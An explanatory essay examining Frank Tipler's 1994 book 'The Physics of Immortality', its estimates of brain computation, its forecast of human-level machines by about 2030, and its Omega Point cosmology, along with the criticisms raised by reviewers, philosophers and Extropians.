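# Frank Tipler's forecasts of machine intelligence in The Physics of Immortality

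## What Tipler predicted about thinking machines, and by when

Frank J. Tipler, a professor of mathematical physics at Tulane University, wrote *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) for general readers and put the hard mathematics in an appendix. On page 1 he promised a testable physical theory of a God who will one day resurrect everyone who has ever lived. He treated theology as a branch of cosmology and a person as a computer program running on a machine called the brain.

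The theory requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Tipler argued that intelligent life could fill such a universe, steer its collapse and process information without limit up to a single final state. He called that state the Omega Point and acknowledged in *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989) that he took the name from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

The first steps towards this end come much sooner, and Chapter II of the book dates them. By the estimates on page 18, the brightening Sun will wipe out life on Earth in 900 million to 1.5 billion years, so life has to leave. Tipler thought existing rockets were good enough to begin with, but people lacked a computer that could run a spacecraft light-years from spare parts and instructions. He called the assumption that humans can eventually build an intelligent machine the Strong AI Postulate, and spent more than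 twenty pages defending it.

### The test and the brain

Tipler's standard for machine intelligence was the Turing test, named after the computer scientist Alan Turing. A person types questions to two closed rooms, one holding a human and the other a computer, and tries to tell from the answers which is which. In the version on page 21, the questioning goes on for "days and weeks and years". Tipler held that a machine that passes is a person and has a person's rights. No computer of his day came close to passing, so he felt he could smash his desktop computer without being arrested for murder.

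To estimate when thinking machines would arrive, Tipler needed figures for the brain's memory and speed. On pages 22 and 23, he put the brain at 10 billion neurons, each with about 100,000 connections to others. One bit per neuron gives 10¹⁰ bits of memory, and one bit per connection gives 10¹⁵, the figure he chose. A Viennese colleague telephoned a neurobiologist on his behalf. The neurobiologist complained that physicists are always trying to quantify the unquantifiable, then offered a higher range, up to 10¹⁷ bits.

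Tipler measured the brain's speed in flops, or arithmetic operations per second. Between 1% and 10% of the neurons fire at any one time, he wrote, about 100 times a second. Using the lower percentage and counting each firing of a neuron as one operation, he got 10 gigaflops, or 10 billion operations a second. Counting one operation per firing for each synapse, the junction between two neurons, he got 10 teraflops, or 10 trillion a second.

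Tipler's second multiplication does not give his top speed of 10 teraflops. With 10¹⁵ synapses, his firing rates give 1,000 to 10,000 teraflops. If a tenth of the neurons are firing, 10 teraflops corresponds to only about 100 connections per neuron. An earlier version of the estimate, in Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), uses the same firing rates and memory range but gives a top speed of 1,000 gigaflops (1 teraflop), a tenth of the later figure. Neither top speed follows from the synapse count.

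Tipler had a second source of support for his estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out how much computing the retina and optic nerve do, scaled that up to the whole brain, and also reached 10 teraflops. Moravec (1998), a chapter of his next book, raised that figure tenfold to 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Later estimates have also lowered the inputs to Tipler's calculation. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, from AI Impacts, used roughly 2 to 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons that fire 0.1 to 2 times a second. At one operation per signal, that makes 18 to 640 teraflops, so Tipler's answer was more accurate than his premises. A report on brain computation from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gives a best guess of about 1,000 teraflops for one type of brain model, and warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

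### Two growth rates

The fastest computer in the book is the CM-5, a 100-gigaflop machine that the firm Thinking Machines shipped to Los Alamos in January 1992. It cost $10 million and had a hundredth of the computing speed Tipler estimated for the human brain. The firm's chief scientist, Danny Hillis, said he would build a 2-teraflop model for anybody with $200 million.

Tipler gave two rates of growth in computer speed on pages 23 and 24 and never reconciled them. Supercomputers had become 100 times faster in the previous seven years, doubling in speed about once a year. Over the previous forty years, by Moravec's reckoning, computers had become 1,000 times faster every twenty years, doubling every two. (Moravec's curve, in the essay *After Life*, tracks calculating power per dollar, which need not grow at the same rate as the speed of the fastest machine.) Starting from the CM-5, supercomputers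 would reach 10 teraflops in 1999 at the faster rate and in 2005 at the slower one. Tipler wrote "by the end of the decade", which matches the faster rate.

Tipler also reported a consensus among experts that supercomputers would be in the 1,000-teraflop range by 2002, and called this consistent with the recent hundredfold gain. The forecast is a good deal more optimistic than that, because going from 0.1 to 1,000 teraflops is a 10,000-fold increase, which would take fourteen years at the recent rate of a hundredfold every seven years.

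| Speed the brain needs | Where the figure comes from | Reached at 100-fold in 7 years | Reached at 1,000-fold in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 teraflops | Tipler's estimate | 1999 | 2005 |
| 1,000 teraflops | His firing rates, 1% of neurons active | 2006 | 2019 |
| 10,000 teraflops | His firing rates, 10% active | 2009 | 2025 |
| 100,000 teraflops | Upper bound by the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz | 2013 | 2032 |

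These dates are for the world's fastest machine and are projected from a speed of 100 gigaflops at the start of 1992. Tipler adopted Moravec's estimate that personal computers lag about thirty years behind. Counting from the end of the 1990s, he expected a desktop machine with the brain's capacity to cost a few thousand dollars by 2030.

Two other estimates give about the same date, so it doesn't depend on that derivation alone. *After Life*, which Moravec wrote in 1989, predicts human equivalence in a supercomputer in a little over twenty years and in a personal computer in forty. The supercomputer comes later and the lag is shorter, so the desktop date is about the same. The other estimate leaves out supercomputers. Tipler's own desktop ran at a few megaflops, or million operations a second, so it had to become a few million times faster. At the slow rate, this takes a little more than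 forty years, until the mid-2030s.

Tipler knew that his figure for the brain might be badly low, but he explained on page 24 why this did not worry him. If the machine needs 10¹⁷ bits and 100,000 teraflops, he argued, his estimates are out by "a mere factor of 100", and computers gain a factor of 100 in seven years. The principle is sound, because when capacity grows exponentially, multiplying the requirement only adds years to the wait. Bostrom (1998) reasoned in the same way in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that a tenfold error would shift his upper date by three to five years. But Tipler's factor of 100 is right only for memory. Going from 10 to 100,000 teraflops is a factor of 10,000, which adds fourteen years at the fast rate and nearly twenty-seven at the slow one. With the thirty-year lag, the bottom row of the table gives 2043 or 2062 for a brain on the desktop, where Tipler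 had allowed for 2037.

These forecasts cover only hardware, and Tipler made no separate estimate of how long the software would take. He said nobody could simply write an intelligent program in finished form. It would have to learn what words mean as children do, by using them among people and noticing what happens. He had watched his two daughters, aged four and seven in 1993, go from misusing words to using them well. He wrote on page 43 that neither could have passed the Turing test before the age of one, and that both now passed it with ease. He thought a program with the right start would likewise "bootstrap itself into intelligence".

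That shifts much of the work from programming the machine to raising it, though somebody must still supply the right starting point. Bostrom, who was as hopeful as Tipler about hardware, devoted a section to this question. He thought the learning rules might be few and simple, but recognised that the project could be unexpectedly hard if each faculty of the brain depends on its own complicated inborn wiring.

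Tipler concluded, also on page 43, that people should be able to make a machine at least as intelligent as a human being "in about thirty-odd years". Counted from 1994, that means the middle or late 2020s, and page 54 gives 2030. In *But We Shall All Be Changed*, Tipler (2009), then aged 62, still predicted that humanity would create human-level artificial intelligence before he died.

### Penrose and Searle

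Two arguments challenged the postulate itself. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose based his on Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so does something that no computer working by fixed rules could do.

Tipler first answered that the argument applies to humans too. A critic of the Oxford philosopher John Lucas, an earlier proponent of the argument, had devised the sentence "John Lucas cannot consistently make this judgment". Everybody except Lucas can affirm it without contradiction, yet nobody concludes that Lucas is less than human. Tipler also quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who pointed out that constructing a Gödel sentence takes one line of code. This is a good reply, because the mathematician knows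 the sentence to be true only by assuming that the system is consistent, and a program can make that assumption too.

But he put more weight on physics. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had derived a limit on the number of distinct quantum states that a region of finite size and energy can be in. In a later essay, *From 2100 to the End of Time*, Tipler gave the limit for a human body as about 2 × 10⁴⁵ bytes. A person therefore has a finite number of possible states, and Tipler concluded on page 31 of the book that a person is a finite state machine. Such a machine moves in discrete steps, and a finite table determines its next state and its output from its present state and its input. His example in the book has two states and only records whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. A human being would have a much longer table.

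The rest of the book depends on two terms, emulation and uploading. A computer with enough memory can hold the table of any finite state machine and behave exactly as that machine does. Tipler called such a perfect simulation an emulation. Uploading a machine means moving it from its own hardware into an emulation on another computer, and an uploaded person is a human mind running this way.

Penrose accepted the Bekenstein bound. Over lunch at a conference in Berkeley in 1992, with the physicist Paul Davies as moderator, he told Tipler that the number of possible states is too large for random jumps among them ever to account for progress in mathematics. He argued that something beyond known quantum mechanics must govern the jumps. Tipler replied that evolution had produced the human body through chance and selection, and could have produced mathematics the same way. He added that even an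 unknown force would leave the number of states finite, and that the force could be counted as an outside input.

That last step concedes too much, because if the mysterious ingredient arrives as input, the table no longer contains the thing in dispute. The bound shows that some finite table describes whatever a person will do in a lifetime, but not that a computer could work out the table from the laws of physics, which is what Penrose denied. It also doesn't help with the date, since 2 × 10⁴⁵ bytes is more than 10³⁰ times the memory Tipler wanted for his machine. The older reply from Lucas's critics is a stronger answer to Penrose.

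The philosopher John Searle granted that a computer might pass the test but denied that it would understand anything. He imagined himself in a closed room with books that make up a program for conversing in Chinese. People outside pass him slips of Chinese writing under the door. He follows the books, copies out the marks they prescribe and passes them back, and the people outside believe that someone inside speaks Chinese, though he doesn't know a word of it. Searle argued that since running the program gives him no understanding, it would give a computer none either.

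Tipler answers on page 40 that nobody could carry out the program by hand, as the man in Searle's room is supposed to. A program of 10¹⁵ bits would fill more than 100 million books. A brain can find any memory in about 100 seconds, so the man has 100 seconds to take down every book, glance through it and put it back. If each book weighs half a kilogram and is moved one metre, he would need the output of 300 million large nuclear power stations. Searle had also suggested that the man might memorize the books, which Tipler calculated would take 10,000 years at an hour per book.

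The calculation is correct but doesn't address Searle's question, which was whether following rules amounts to understanding and is the same at any speed. Nearly all the energy goes into moving each book one metre in a millionth of a second. If the man took ten seconds per book, ordinary muscle power would be enough, but one pass through the library would take about thirty years, and the room would be too slow to pass Tipler's test.

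Tipler gave better answers a page or two later. Searle had imagined the whole population of India carrying out the simulation, and Tipler replied that a nation can know what none of its members knows. No single person knows how to make a car starting from ore, yet cars get made. In the same way, a brain thinks although none of its neurons does. Searle also objected that programs manipulate symbols without understanding what they mean. Tipler answered that meaning comes from a program's connections with the world. For example, "5546" means "open valve 46" when the computer runs an oil refinery, but means nothing when the computer sits on a desk. Philosophers still disagree about whether such replies succeed. Tipler's forecast doesn't depend on them, because it concerns a machine that passes a test of behaviour, and Searle accepted that a machine might do so.

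### Trading with one's superiors

Tipler thought the fear of thinking machines was ignorant, and on page 43 he responded to it with the economic theory of comparative advantage. The theory holds that two parties who differ in their relative efficiencies both gain from trade, even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose a machine can make 100 circuit boards or 50 meals in an hour, and a person can make one board or two meals. In the time it takes to make one meal, the machine could make two boards and the person could make half a board. If they trade one board for one meal, the person can cook for an hour and exchange the two meals for two boards, instead of making only one board. The machine gives up two boards for two meals, instead of the four boards it would forgo by cooking them itself, so both are better off, consistent with the theory.

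The theory doesn't determine how well off the person will be. If an hour of machine time costs a dollar, a meal from the machine costs two cents, and nobody will pay the person more than four cents for an hour of cooking. People can copy machines but not workers, and the copies will compete for the land and energy that people need to live. The person may still be better off trading than living in isolation, yet be unable to afford dinner.

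The comparison is only between trading and not trading, but a much stronger party can also take what it wants. Tipler reassured readers that it would be unwise to enslave or murder intelligent machines, and that the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* was friendly until people attacked it, but a novel is weak evidence. His notes mention a better-documented case on pages 350 and 351, where he says that Europeans took land from non-Europeans after Columbus. He raised it to argue that settlers in space would do no such harm, because he believed nobody else is out there, but he did not ask what it implies for humans who share a planet with machines superior to them.

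Tipler's main argument for building intelligent machines was that without them the human race could not leave the Earth and would die with it.

### The probe and its timetable

Tipler proposed using a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft with human-level intelligence that builds copies of itself from the asteroids and other debris around a star and sends them on to further stars. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who had outlined how a machine could construct anything, including itself. Humanity would pay only for the first probe, since the rest would be built from material found in space.

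Tipler's plan depended on making the probe small. He assumed a 100-gram payload in which nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of single atoms, put every atom to use. The payload would contain about 10²⁴ atoms and store one bit in each. He allowed 10¹⁵ bits for a mind and 100,000 times as much for a simulated body and surroundings, so each passenger would need about 10²⁰ bits and the payload could hold a city of 10,000. The probe could also carry genetic data, synthesise human egg cells on arrival, grow them in artificial wombs and have robot nannies bring up the children. The London Review of Books' review, *Anyone for eternity*, described this as an extra for sentimentalists.

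He priced two ways of getting it there, both adapted from the physicist Robert Forward. In the first, a 250-gigawatt laser orbiting the Sun pushes a sail eight kilometres across to nine-tenths of the speed of light. Tipler put the cost at $260 billion, about five times that of the Apollo programme, and expected a launch within a few centuries, once people were rich enough for the sum to look small. The second is a rocket, small enough to hold in the palm of a hand, that heats 1.6 kilograms of hydrogen with 3.6 milligrams of antimatter. It reaches only a tenth of the speed of light, but would cost about $4 million if the price of antimatter fell to a hoped-for $1 million per milligram.

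Tipler placed the launch of the cheap rocket in the middle of the twenty-first century. On page 54 he wrote that it could fly by the end of the 1990s if the computers were ready, meaning atomic-scale memory and a molecule-sized constructor. He expected those to exist by the time a machine passed the Turing test, in 2030. He did not estimate the constructor's date independently, so a delay in either technology would delay the launch. The later essay *From 2100 to the End of Time* describes a slower timeline, with AIs and uploaded humans just beginning to settle other stars in 2100.

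On page 55, Tipler calculates how long probes would take to settle the galaxy. A probe crosses ten light-years in about ten years and takes fifty more to start making copies, so settlement advances ten light-years every sixty years. At that rate, settling the galaxy, which is 100,000 light-years across, takes 600,000 years. But the ten-year crossing requires the laser-driven probe, which Tipler did not expect for centuries. The $4 million rocket would need a hundred years to cover the same distance, so each step would take 150 years and settling the galaxy would take 1.5 million. The difference hardly matters for his larger purpose, since he gave life between 5 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ years to spread through the rest of the universe before the collapse begins.

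## The argument for endless computation, and what reviewers made of it

Tipler wanted probes at every star because he thought life would have to manage the end of the universe. A closed universe collapses whatever its inhabitants do, and in most such collapses they would run out of usable energy and lose contact with one another. Tipler argued that life could avoid both by controlling how the universe shrinks, as long as life was nearly everywhere when the collapse began. In his computer simulation, life occupies a third of the universe after 10¹⁶ years, 90% after 10¹⁸, when the universe is close to its greatest size, and the rest early in the collapse.

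### Steering the collapse

Tipler relied on chaos because nobody could move a universe by brute force. In a chaotic system, a tiny change grows exponentially into a huge one. The Earth's position in its orbit is chaotic. Any displacement doubles every 3.5 million years, he wrote on page 63, so a butterfly flying one metre to another flower can move the Earth to the far side of the Sun in 500 million years. His figure of 500 million years is about right. A half-gram butterfly that moves one metre shifts the Earth by roughly 10⁻²⁸ metres, and 131 doublings, which take 460 million years, increase that to the width of the orbit.

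Barrow had shown that the rates at which a universe collapses in different directions are chaotic too. Life could not stop the collapse, but with small pushes it could make the universe shrink quickly along one direction and keep its size along the others. (That is the version in Chapter IV. In Chapter II, two directions shrink and one keeps its size.)

Uneven collapse supplies energy because radiation heats up as space compresses it, making the sky hotter in a shrinking direction than in a steady one. An engine can run on this difference, much as life on Earth runs on the difference between the hot Sun and cold space. The temperatures differ by the same ratio as the sizes, so if one direction shrinks to a seventieth the size of the others, an ideal engine could turn 69/70 of the heat it absorbs into work.

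The same manoeuvre removes horizons, the boundaries beyond which signals can never arrive in the time that remains. In a closed universe that collapses evenly, every observer eventually loses touch with every other, however near, and Tipler pointed out that a brain could not work if its two halves lost touch. But when the universe shrinks by a factor of about 70 in only one direction, light has time to travel all the way round it in that direction. The physicist Charles Misner had worked out that if the universe does this in each of its three directions in turn, and repeats the series infinitely often, light goes round infinitely many times in every direction and no horizons remain. Each series reduces the universe's volume by a factor of about 340,000.

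Misner had proposed this for the beginning of the universe, but gave it up when he realised how improbable such a sequence is. Tipler revived it for the end of the universe, where life would bring the sequence about. Under Penrose's definition of the boundary of time, two histories end at the same point if signals can pass between them until the end. Without horizons, all histories end at one point, which is the Omega Point.

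Civilisations in every region have to push in the same direction, but they have no time to agree on a plan. Light can cross from the Earth to the far side of the universe only once before the collapse begins, so no reply could come back. Tipler answered on page 65 that they don't need a plan. If the universe is roughly uniform, it will begin to shrink faster in the same direction everywhere, and each civilisation will increase the difference for its own benefit. This assumes that every region still has a civilisation able and willing to do so 10¹⁸ years after the probes set out.

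### Infinite time before a finite end

Tipler defined life as information that natural selection preserves. On pages 132 and 133, he set three conditions for saying that life continues forever:

1. Information processing continues along at least one history all the way to the end of time.
2. The total amount of information processed within signalling range of that history is infinite.
3. The amount of information stored at any one time grows without limit as the end approaches.

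The second condition can be met in a universe with a finite lifetime because Tipler measured life by the number of thoughts, which he called subjective time, rather than by clock time. Suppose a being takes half a second over one thought, a quarter of a second over the next, an eighth over the one after that, and so on. It would have infinitely many thoughts within one second, so in subjective time its life would have no end.

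Thinking at this pace takes a great deal of energy. The minimum energy needed to store a bit is proportional to the temperature, so the number of bits that life can store depends on power divided by temperature, added up over the remaining time. Near the end, the temperature rises towards infinity, so each bit takes more energy than the last. Tipler calculated that the power available from an uneven collapse rises fast enough that the total number of bits is still infinite.

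Tipler added the third condition because a finite state machine that ran forever would have to repeat itself, and he found such an Eternal Return morally repugnant. The philosopher John Leslie disagreed in the London Review of Books, arguing that an agony is no less bad, and a pleasure no less good, for being an exact repeat of an earlier one. If Leslie is right, the third condition reflects a preference for progress and is not part of what living forever means.

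Tipler also used the conditions to rule out a rival proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson had suggested that life in a universe that expands forever could think more and more slowly as the temperature fell, and so have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. Tipler replied that either the parts of such a civilisation would drift so far apart that signals between them would need more energy than the civilisation had, or the universe would expand too fast for larger and larger memories to form. He concluded that the universe must be closed.

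### Raising the dead

Tipler proposed two ways to bring back the dead as emulations. Light that left people during their lives is still travelling, and without horizons it will eventually reach the beings near the Omega Point, who could try to reconstruct those people from it. If they cannot read the light, they could instead emulate every possible human being, which would include everyone who has ever lived.

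Simulating every possible human being requires only a large enough computer, since the Bekenstein bound allows a human being at most about 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ possible states. An exact copy might also need its surroundings, because quantum mechanics links people to whatever they have interacted with. Parents, for example, could not come back without their children. Tipler therefore also counted all possible visible universes, using Penrose's figure of 10 to the power 10¹²³. Because this number is finite and the available memory grows without limit, simulating them all must eventually take up only an insignificant part of that memory.

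Memory grows roughly in inverse proportion to the time left, and Tipler calculated on page 225 that exact copies might have to wait until the last 10 to the power −10¹²³ of a second. Physicists do not expect general relativity to hold over intervals shorter than the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ of a second. Tipler mentioned the Planck time here only to say that the choice of units makes no difference to such a number. But he explained on page 213 that his predictions assume the known laws only until the collapse reaches the temperature corresponding to the Planck time, so exact resurrection may fall in a period that known physics does not cover. He thought a less exact copy that preserved the essential personality would be good enough and could come much sooner, though not for thousands of years.

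### From possible to certain

Tipler's argument so far concerns what could happen, since life must fill and steer the universe only if it is to survive. He had two arguments that it will survive. One, in his first chapter, was to propose eternal life as a postulate, because physicists favour beautiful assumptions and he could think of nothing uglier than extermination. The philosopher Graham Oppy replied in *Colonising the Galaxies*, written about five years after the book, that the theory's main beauty seems to be that it promises people what they want.

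The other argument, on pages 212 and 213, is meant as a proof. According to Tipler, a universe exists physically only if it contains observers who find that they exist. If all life in a universe died out, that universe would cease to exist at the same instant. Any universe that continues to exist must therefore contain life.

Tipler's proof ties existence to being observed, which makes its conclusion true by definition, and few people would accept the definition. Leslie called the link very controversial and noted that mathematicians seem able to talk sensibly about worlds that nobody perceives. Tipler says the universe could exist before life because the Omega Point will observe it, but that assumes what he set out to prove. The proof also lets the laws of physics change when life would otherwise end. Life could then last forever in a universe that never collapses, so the postulate that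 life is everlasting would no longer support his prediction of a closed universe.

In *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, Hans-Dieter Mutschler (1995), who taught theology and philosophy in Frankfurt, argued against Tipler that physics cannot show that anything exists necessarily, because it rests on experiment. He added that computers exist because people decided to build them, and that a world with the same laws might have none. He also asked what would happen if humanity decided not to colonise the cosmos. This is a good question, because Tipler's equations show what life could do to a collapsing universe but not what living beings will choose to do.

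Tipler claimed only that the resurrection would probably happen. He thought that future beings would recreate the past in their search for total knowledge, and he used game theory to explain why they would then keep the resurrected alive. Robert Axelrod and others had found that when two parties expect to meet repeatedly, each does best by treating the other well until it has reason not to. Because no horizons separate them, all beings near the Omega Point can expect to meet infinitely often. Keeping the resurrected alive would also use almost none of their resources, so Tipler expected "cheap" altruism to prevail.

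But cooperation benefits players in Axelrod's games because the other side can return a favour or an injury. The dead can do neither, and Tipler himself said on page 245 that they cannot pay for their immortality or enforce it. They would have to rely on a habit of kindness that future beings had formed in dealing with one another.

### Outrage and physics

The publisher advertised the book as "the most dramatic scientific proof of all time", in a passage quoted by Science Musings' *Resurrected bliss, and physics too?* (1994). But Tipler wrote on page 305 that he did not yet believe in the Omega Point himself, because its only support so far was theoretical beauty. Birtel wrote in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, that reactions ranged "from outrage to incredulity". The Los Angeles Times' *Nonfiction* (1994) complained of Tipler's arrogance, which he had admitted in his preface.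 But the astronomer Donald York, in *Something to Offend Everyone*, thought the book wonderful and well written, and Leslie found it fascinating.

The cosmologist George Ellis called the book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in his *Nature* review, "Piety in the Sky" (1994), in a passage Oppy quotes. Ellis's main physical objection was that the rising temperature would break up molecules, then atoms, then nuclei, leaving nothing that could store information reliably.

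Ellis's charge that Tipler ignored this is unfair, because Chapter IV proposes moving life's information out of matter and into waves that use the whole universe as their container. But the proposal is weakly supported. The transfer requires light to circle the universe several times while the universe stays roughly the same size, and Misner's sequence can't meet that requirement because it works by shrinking. Tipler suggested, with support from what he called a rough calculation, that life might slow the collapse by manipulating the Higgs field, which according to particle physics fills all of space.

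Leslie objected in the London Review of Books that a butterfly that wanted to put the Earth in a chosen place half a billion years from now would need to know an enormous amount about everything else that might disturb it, including other butterflies. Scattering scrambles much of the light that carries this information, and quantum events may be unpredictable. Tipler held that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Leslie replied that an observer still cannot know in advance which outcome he will find in his branch.

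Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath went further in a letter to the same paper. He argued that predicting a chaotic system takes infinitely precise information, and that a finite approximation has no predictive power. That claim is too strong. Errors in the Earth's predicted position double every 3.5 million years, so knowing its position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by nearly 12 million years. Finite information therefore allows steering for a finite time, and Tipler's engineers would have to keep measuring and correcting until the end. This doesn't solve Leslie's problem of where all the information would come from.

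Oppy raised the possibility that almost none of the universes compatible with the evidence end in an Omega Point, although he recognised that this would not prove that ours doesn't. He also noted that black holes have their own horizons, so anything alive that fell into one would be cut off from the Omega Point.

### Copies and persons

Even if the physics works and a far-future computer runs an exact emulation of someone who died in 1994, the emulation may not be that person. The philosopher Antony Flew had long argued that a replica of a dead man, however perfect, is not the man, and that rewarding or punishing it for what he did would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for the acts of the other.

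Tipler answered with an argument from quantum mechanics. If two containers hold different gases, letting them mix releases usable energy. A cubic metre of each at atmospheric pressure releases enough to light a 40-watt bulb for an hour. If the gases are the same, mixing them releases none, even if the samples have different origins. Molecules in the same quantum state are therefore identical, and their histories make no physical difference. Tipler concluded that a copy in the same quantum state as a dead person is that person.

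The experiment does not show that much. Identical molecules are still separate molecules, and two cubic metres of oxygen contain twice as many as one cubic metre. Exchanging two of them makes no difference, but Flew was asking whether a dead man gains anything when someone exactly like him comes into existence.

Tipler's other answer is better. People count as the same from one year to the next, even though their bodies replace much of their material and they remember only fragments of what happened. Tipler argued that if future beings could recover as much of a person's pattern as ordinarily survives during life, the result would have as good a claim to be that person as anyone has to be who they were last year. By Tipler's account, Flew made a partial concession at a colloquium at Tulane in 1990. Flew did not believe that anyone would ever make such emulations, but agreed that if they did,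 it would be reasonable to extend the word "person" to them, just as an English court had once decided that a flying boat was a ship.

Oppy argued that an emulation is only a representation of a person, with no flesh and blood and no consciousness. He thought this perfectly obvious, but whether a simulation is only a representation depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, whereas a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Tipler believed that thinking is like adding, and calling an emulation a representation does not settle whether he was right.

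Oppy's stronger objection to the plan to run every possible human being was that nothing would connect the copies with the people who had died. The copy of a woman who died in 1994 would be exactly the same even if she had never been born. There would also be countless near-copies with slightly different memories, and nobody would know which matched a real life. Reconstructing people from light avoids this problem only if the light is still readable.

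Mutschler argued that Tipler's belief in strong AI, the view that human and computer intelligence do not differ in any essential way, empties people's personal histories by turning them into abstractions. The plan to run all possible people supports this criticism, since the lives people actually lived have no special place in a complete catalogue of possible lives. Reconstructing people from light would at least start from something that happened. Mutschler also complained that Tipler had not answered Searle, and observed that opponents of strong AI were clearly in the majority because expectations of computers had kept falling. That observation describes the mood of 1995 and is not evidence of what computers would be able to do later.

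This dispute over strong AI is the only part of the criticism that comes close to addressing Tipler's forecast of intelligent machines, and like Searle's argument it does not affect whether a machine could pass a test of behaviour. The date of 2030 does not depend on a closed universe or on any theory of personal identity. Oppy, who rejected nearly everything else in the book, saw no objection in principle to super-intelligent machines. He did think it unlikely that they would succeed us, and he found Tipler's dates perhaps a little optimistic. Tipler himself was less definite when he returned to the subject on page 218, where he expected computers to reach the human level "probably within a century, certainly within a thousand years".

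### Whether the Omega Point is God

Tipler called the Omega Point God because life near the end would be everywhere, control all matter and energy, and know everything knowable about the physical universe. Oppy replied that these are properties of life on the way to the Omega Point, and that a limit need not share the properties of what approaches it. For example, the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. The Omega Point is a point on the boundary of space and time, and Oppy thought that a point can be neither a person nor a creator. He found support in a 1995 *New Scientist* review by John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, who wrote that Tipler often relied on verbal parallels with theology that needed more careful evaluation. Oppy acknowledged that Polkinghorne also saw "an interesting degree of parallelism".

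Tipler had an important ally in the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, whose questions to scientists Tipler had set out to answer in 1989. Pannenberg (1995), in *Breaking a Taboo*, welcomed a physicist who explained the universe by its future, as Christian teaching about the kingdom of God does. Pannenberg thought it should shame theologians that a self-described atheist saw more room for the resurrection of the dead than many of them did. But he could not see how future beings would bring back the same living creatures when bodies made of carbon could no longer exist, although he admitted that Christian doctrine has a similar difficulty. He also said that Christian hope does not depend on Tipler's physics, because it rests on the resurrection of Jesus, which Tipler did not accept.

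The physicist David Deutsch accepted Tipler's physics but rejected his theology. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he argued that the universe must allow computers that can simulate any physically possible environment. If this holds without restriction, there can be no upper limit on memory or on the number of steps in a computation, and a universe that ends in an Omega Point meets that requirement. But he denied that the beings near the end would be gods, because they would know only a finite amount at any moment, would not have created the world, and could not answer anyone's prayers today. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch treated the theory as refuted because astronomers had since discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

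## The Extropian debate and the tests of the physics

The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. They wanted to use technology to escape the limits of nature and biology. Many already expected intelligent machines and uploaded minds, so the new part of Tipler's book was its argument from physics that such minds need never die.

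The first part of Tipler's story was familiar to the Extropians, as shown by the contents of their magazine, which Reboil's *Extropy* lists. Issue 14 carried Michael Price's review of *The Physics of Immortality* and an article by Robin Hanson on uploads. The magazine had already printed Ralph Merkle's "Uploading Consciousness" and Hanson's "If Uploads Come First".

On the Extropians' email list, John Clark, Anders Sandberg, Hal Finney and Damien Broderick discussed the book in posts between 1996 and 2002. They argued about whether the universe would collapse, whether a copy of a dead person is that person, and whether Tipler should have brought God into it. None of them disputed his date of 2030 for human-level machines in these posts. In a May 2001 thread about Tipler, Lee Corbin took "massive speedups of computing power" for granted (quoted in Sandberg 2001, *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*).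 Sandberg and another member then discussed whether progress would ever level off.

Tipler's timetable made the first star probe depend on human-level AI. Sandberg questioned this premise in *The Tiplerian Scenario*, pointing out that living things reproduce and spread by instinct alone. If he is right, a self-copying probe might be possible before a machine can pass the Turing test.

### Walker's objection

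John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, reviewed the book in October 1994 and did not dispute its claims about technology either. In *Tipler's Physics of Immortality*, Walker (1994) found it easy to imagine AI exceeding human intelligence within 50 years and thought it almost inevitable that life would fill the galaxy. He complained only that others had already explained all this more clearly.

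Walker objected to what Tipler called the Omega Point Boundary Condition. Physicists add a boundary condition to their equations to pick out one solution from many, and Tipler's required the universe to end in an Omega Point with life present. Walker noticed that whenever something threatened to kill everybody near the end, Tipler replied that the boundary condition ruled it out. On page 505, for example, Tipler says the condition prevents quantum fluctuations large enough to destroy life. Walker asked why anyone who believed this should worry about asteroids or nuclear war. He then made up his own boundary condition, under which Jesus would return and raise the dead on Easter Day 2001.

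Walker also compared the memory Tipler wanted with the matter available. He generously estimated that there were 10⁹² particles, but copying every possible visible universe would take 10 to the power 10¹²³ bits. He knew that Tipler meant to store the bits in fields instead of particles, but he found no explanation of how anyone would compute with fields. He also couldn't see what would become of black holes. Even if the steered collapse removed their horizons, he wrote, the singularities inside, where matter is crushed out of existence, would remain.

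Walker joked that he was glad Tipler had not leaned too heavily on nanotechnology, AI or probes, because "it would have given them all a bad name". He overlooked how much Tipler needed all three to get life to the far side of the universe, but the main complaint is sound. A physicist may try out any boundary condition, but it becomes credible by leading to something others can check, not by being used to dismiss difficulties.

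### Clark's defence and Sandberg's doubts

John Clark thought it unfair to call Tipler's theory pseudoscience when experiments could prove it wrong within four or five years. He first sent this defence to the list in March 1996 and repeated it in Clark (1998), a post also called *The Physics of Immortality*. He had put off reading the book because he expected it to be bad, and was surprised to find it "quite good", though he wished Tipler had spent less time justifying existing religious beliefs.

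Clark listed Tipler's predictions, which covered the masses of two particles, the rate at which the universe is expanding, the size it will reach, the unevenness of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a closed universe. He reported that, by Tipler's own rule, one failed prediction would refute the theory. He added three predictions that nobody knew how to test, such as an uneven collapse. Tipler had called his first three predictions "not very strong or useful", and said in their defense that a new theory in physics takes about twenty years to produce a good one.

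In *Tipler and Uploading*, Clark (1996) replied to Damien Broderick, who had said he would refuse a lethal injection offered in exchange for a perfect copy of himself, or a hundred copies. Clark thought it self-evident that a perfect emulation of a person is that person, so he had no objection to the resurrection. His only doubt was whether physics allows infinitely many calculations in a finite time. If it does, he expected everything else to follow.

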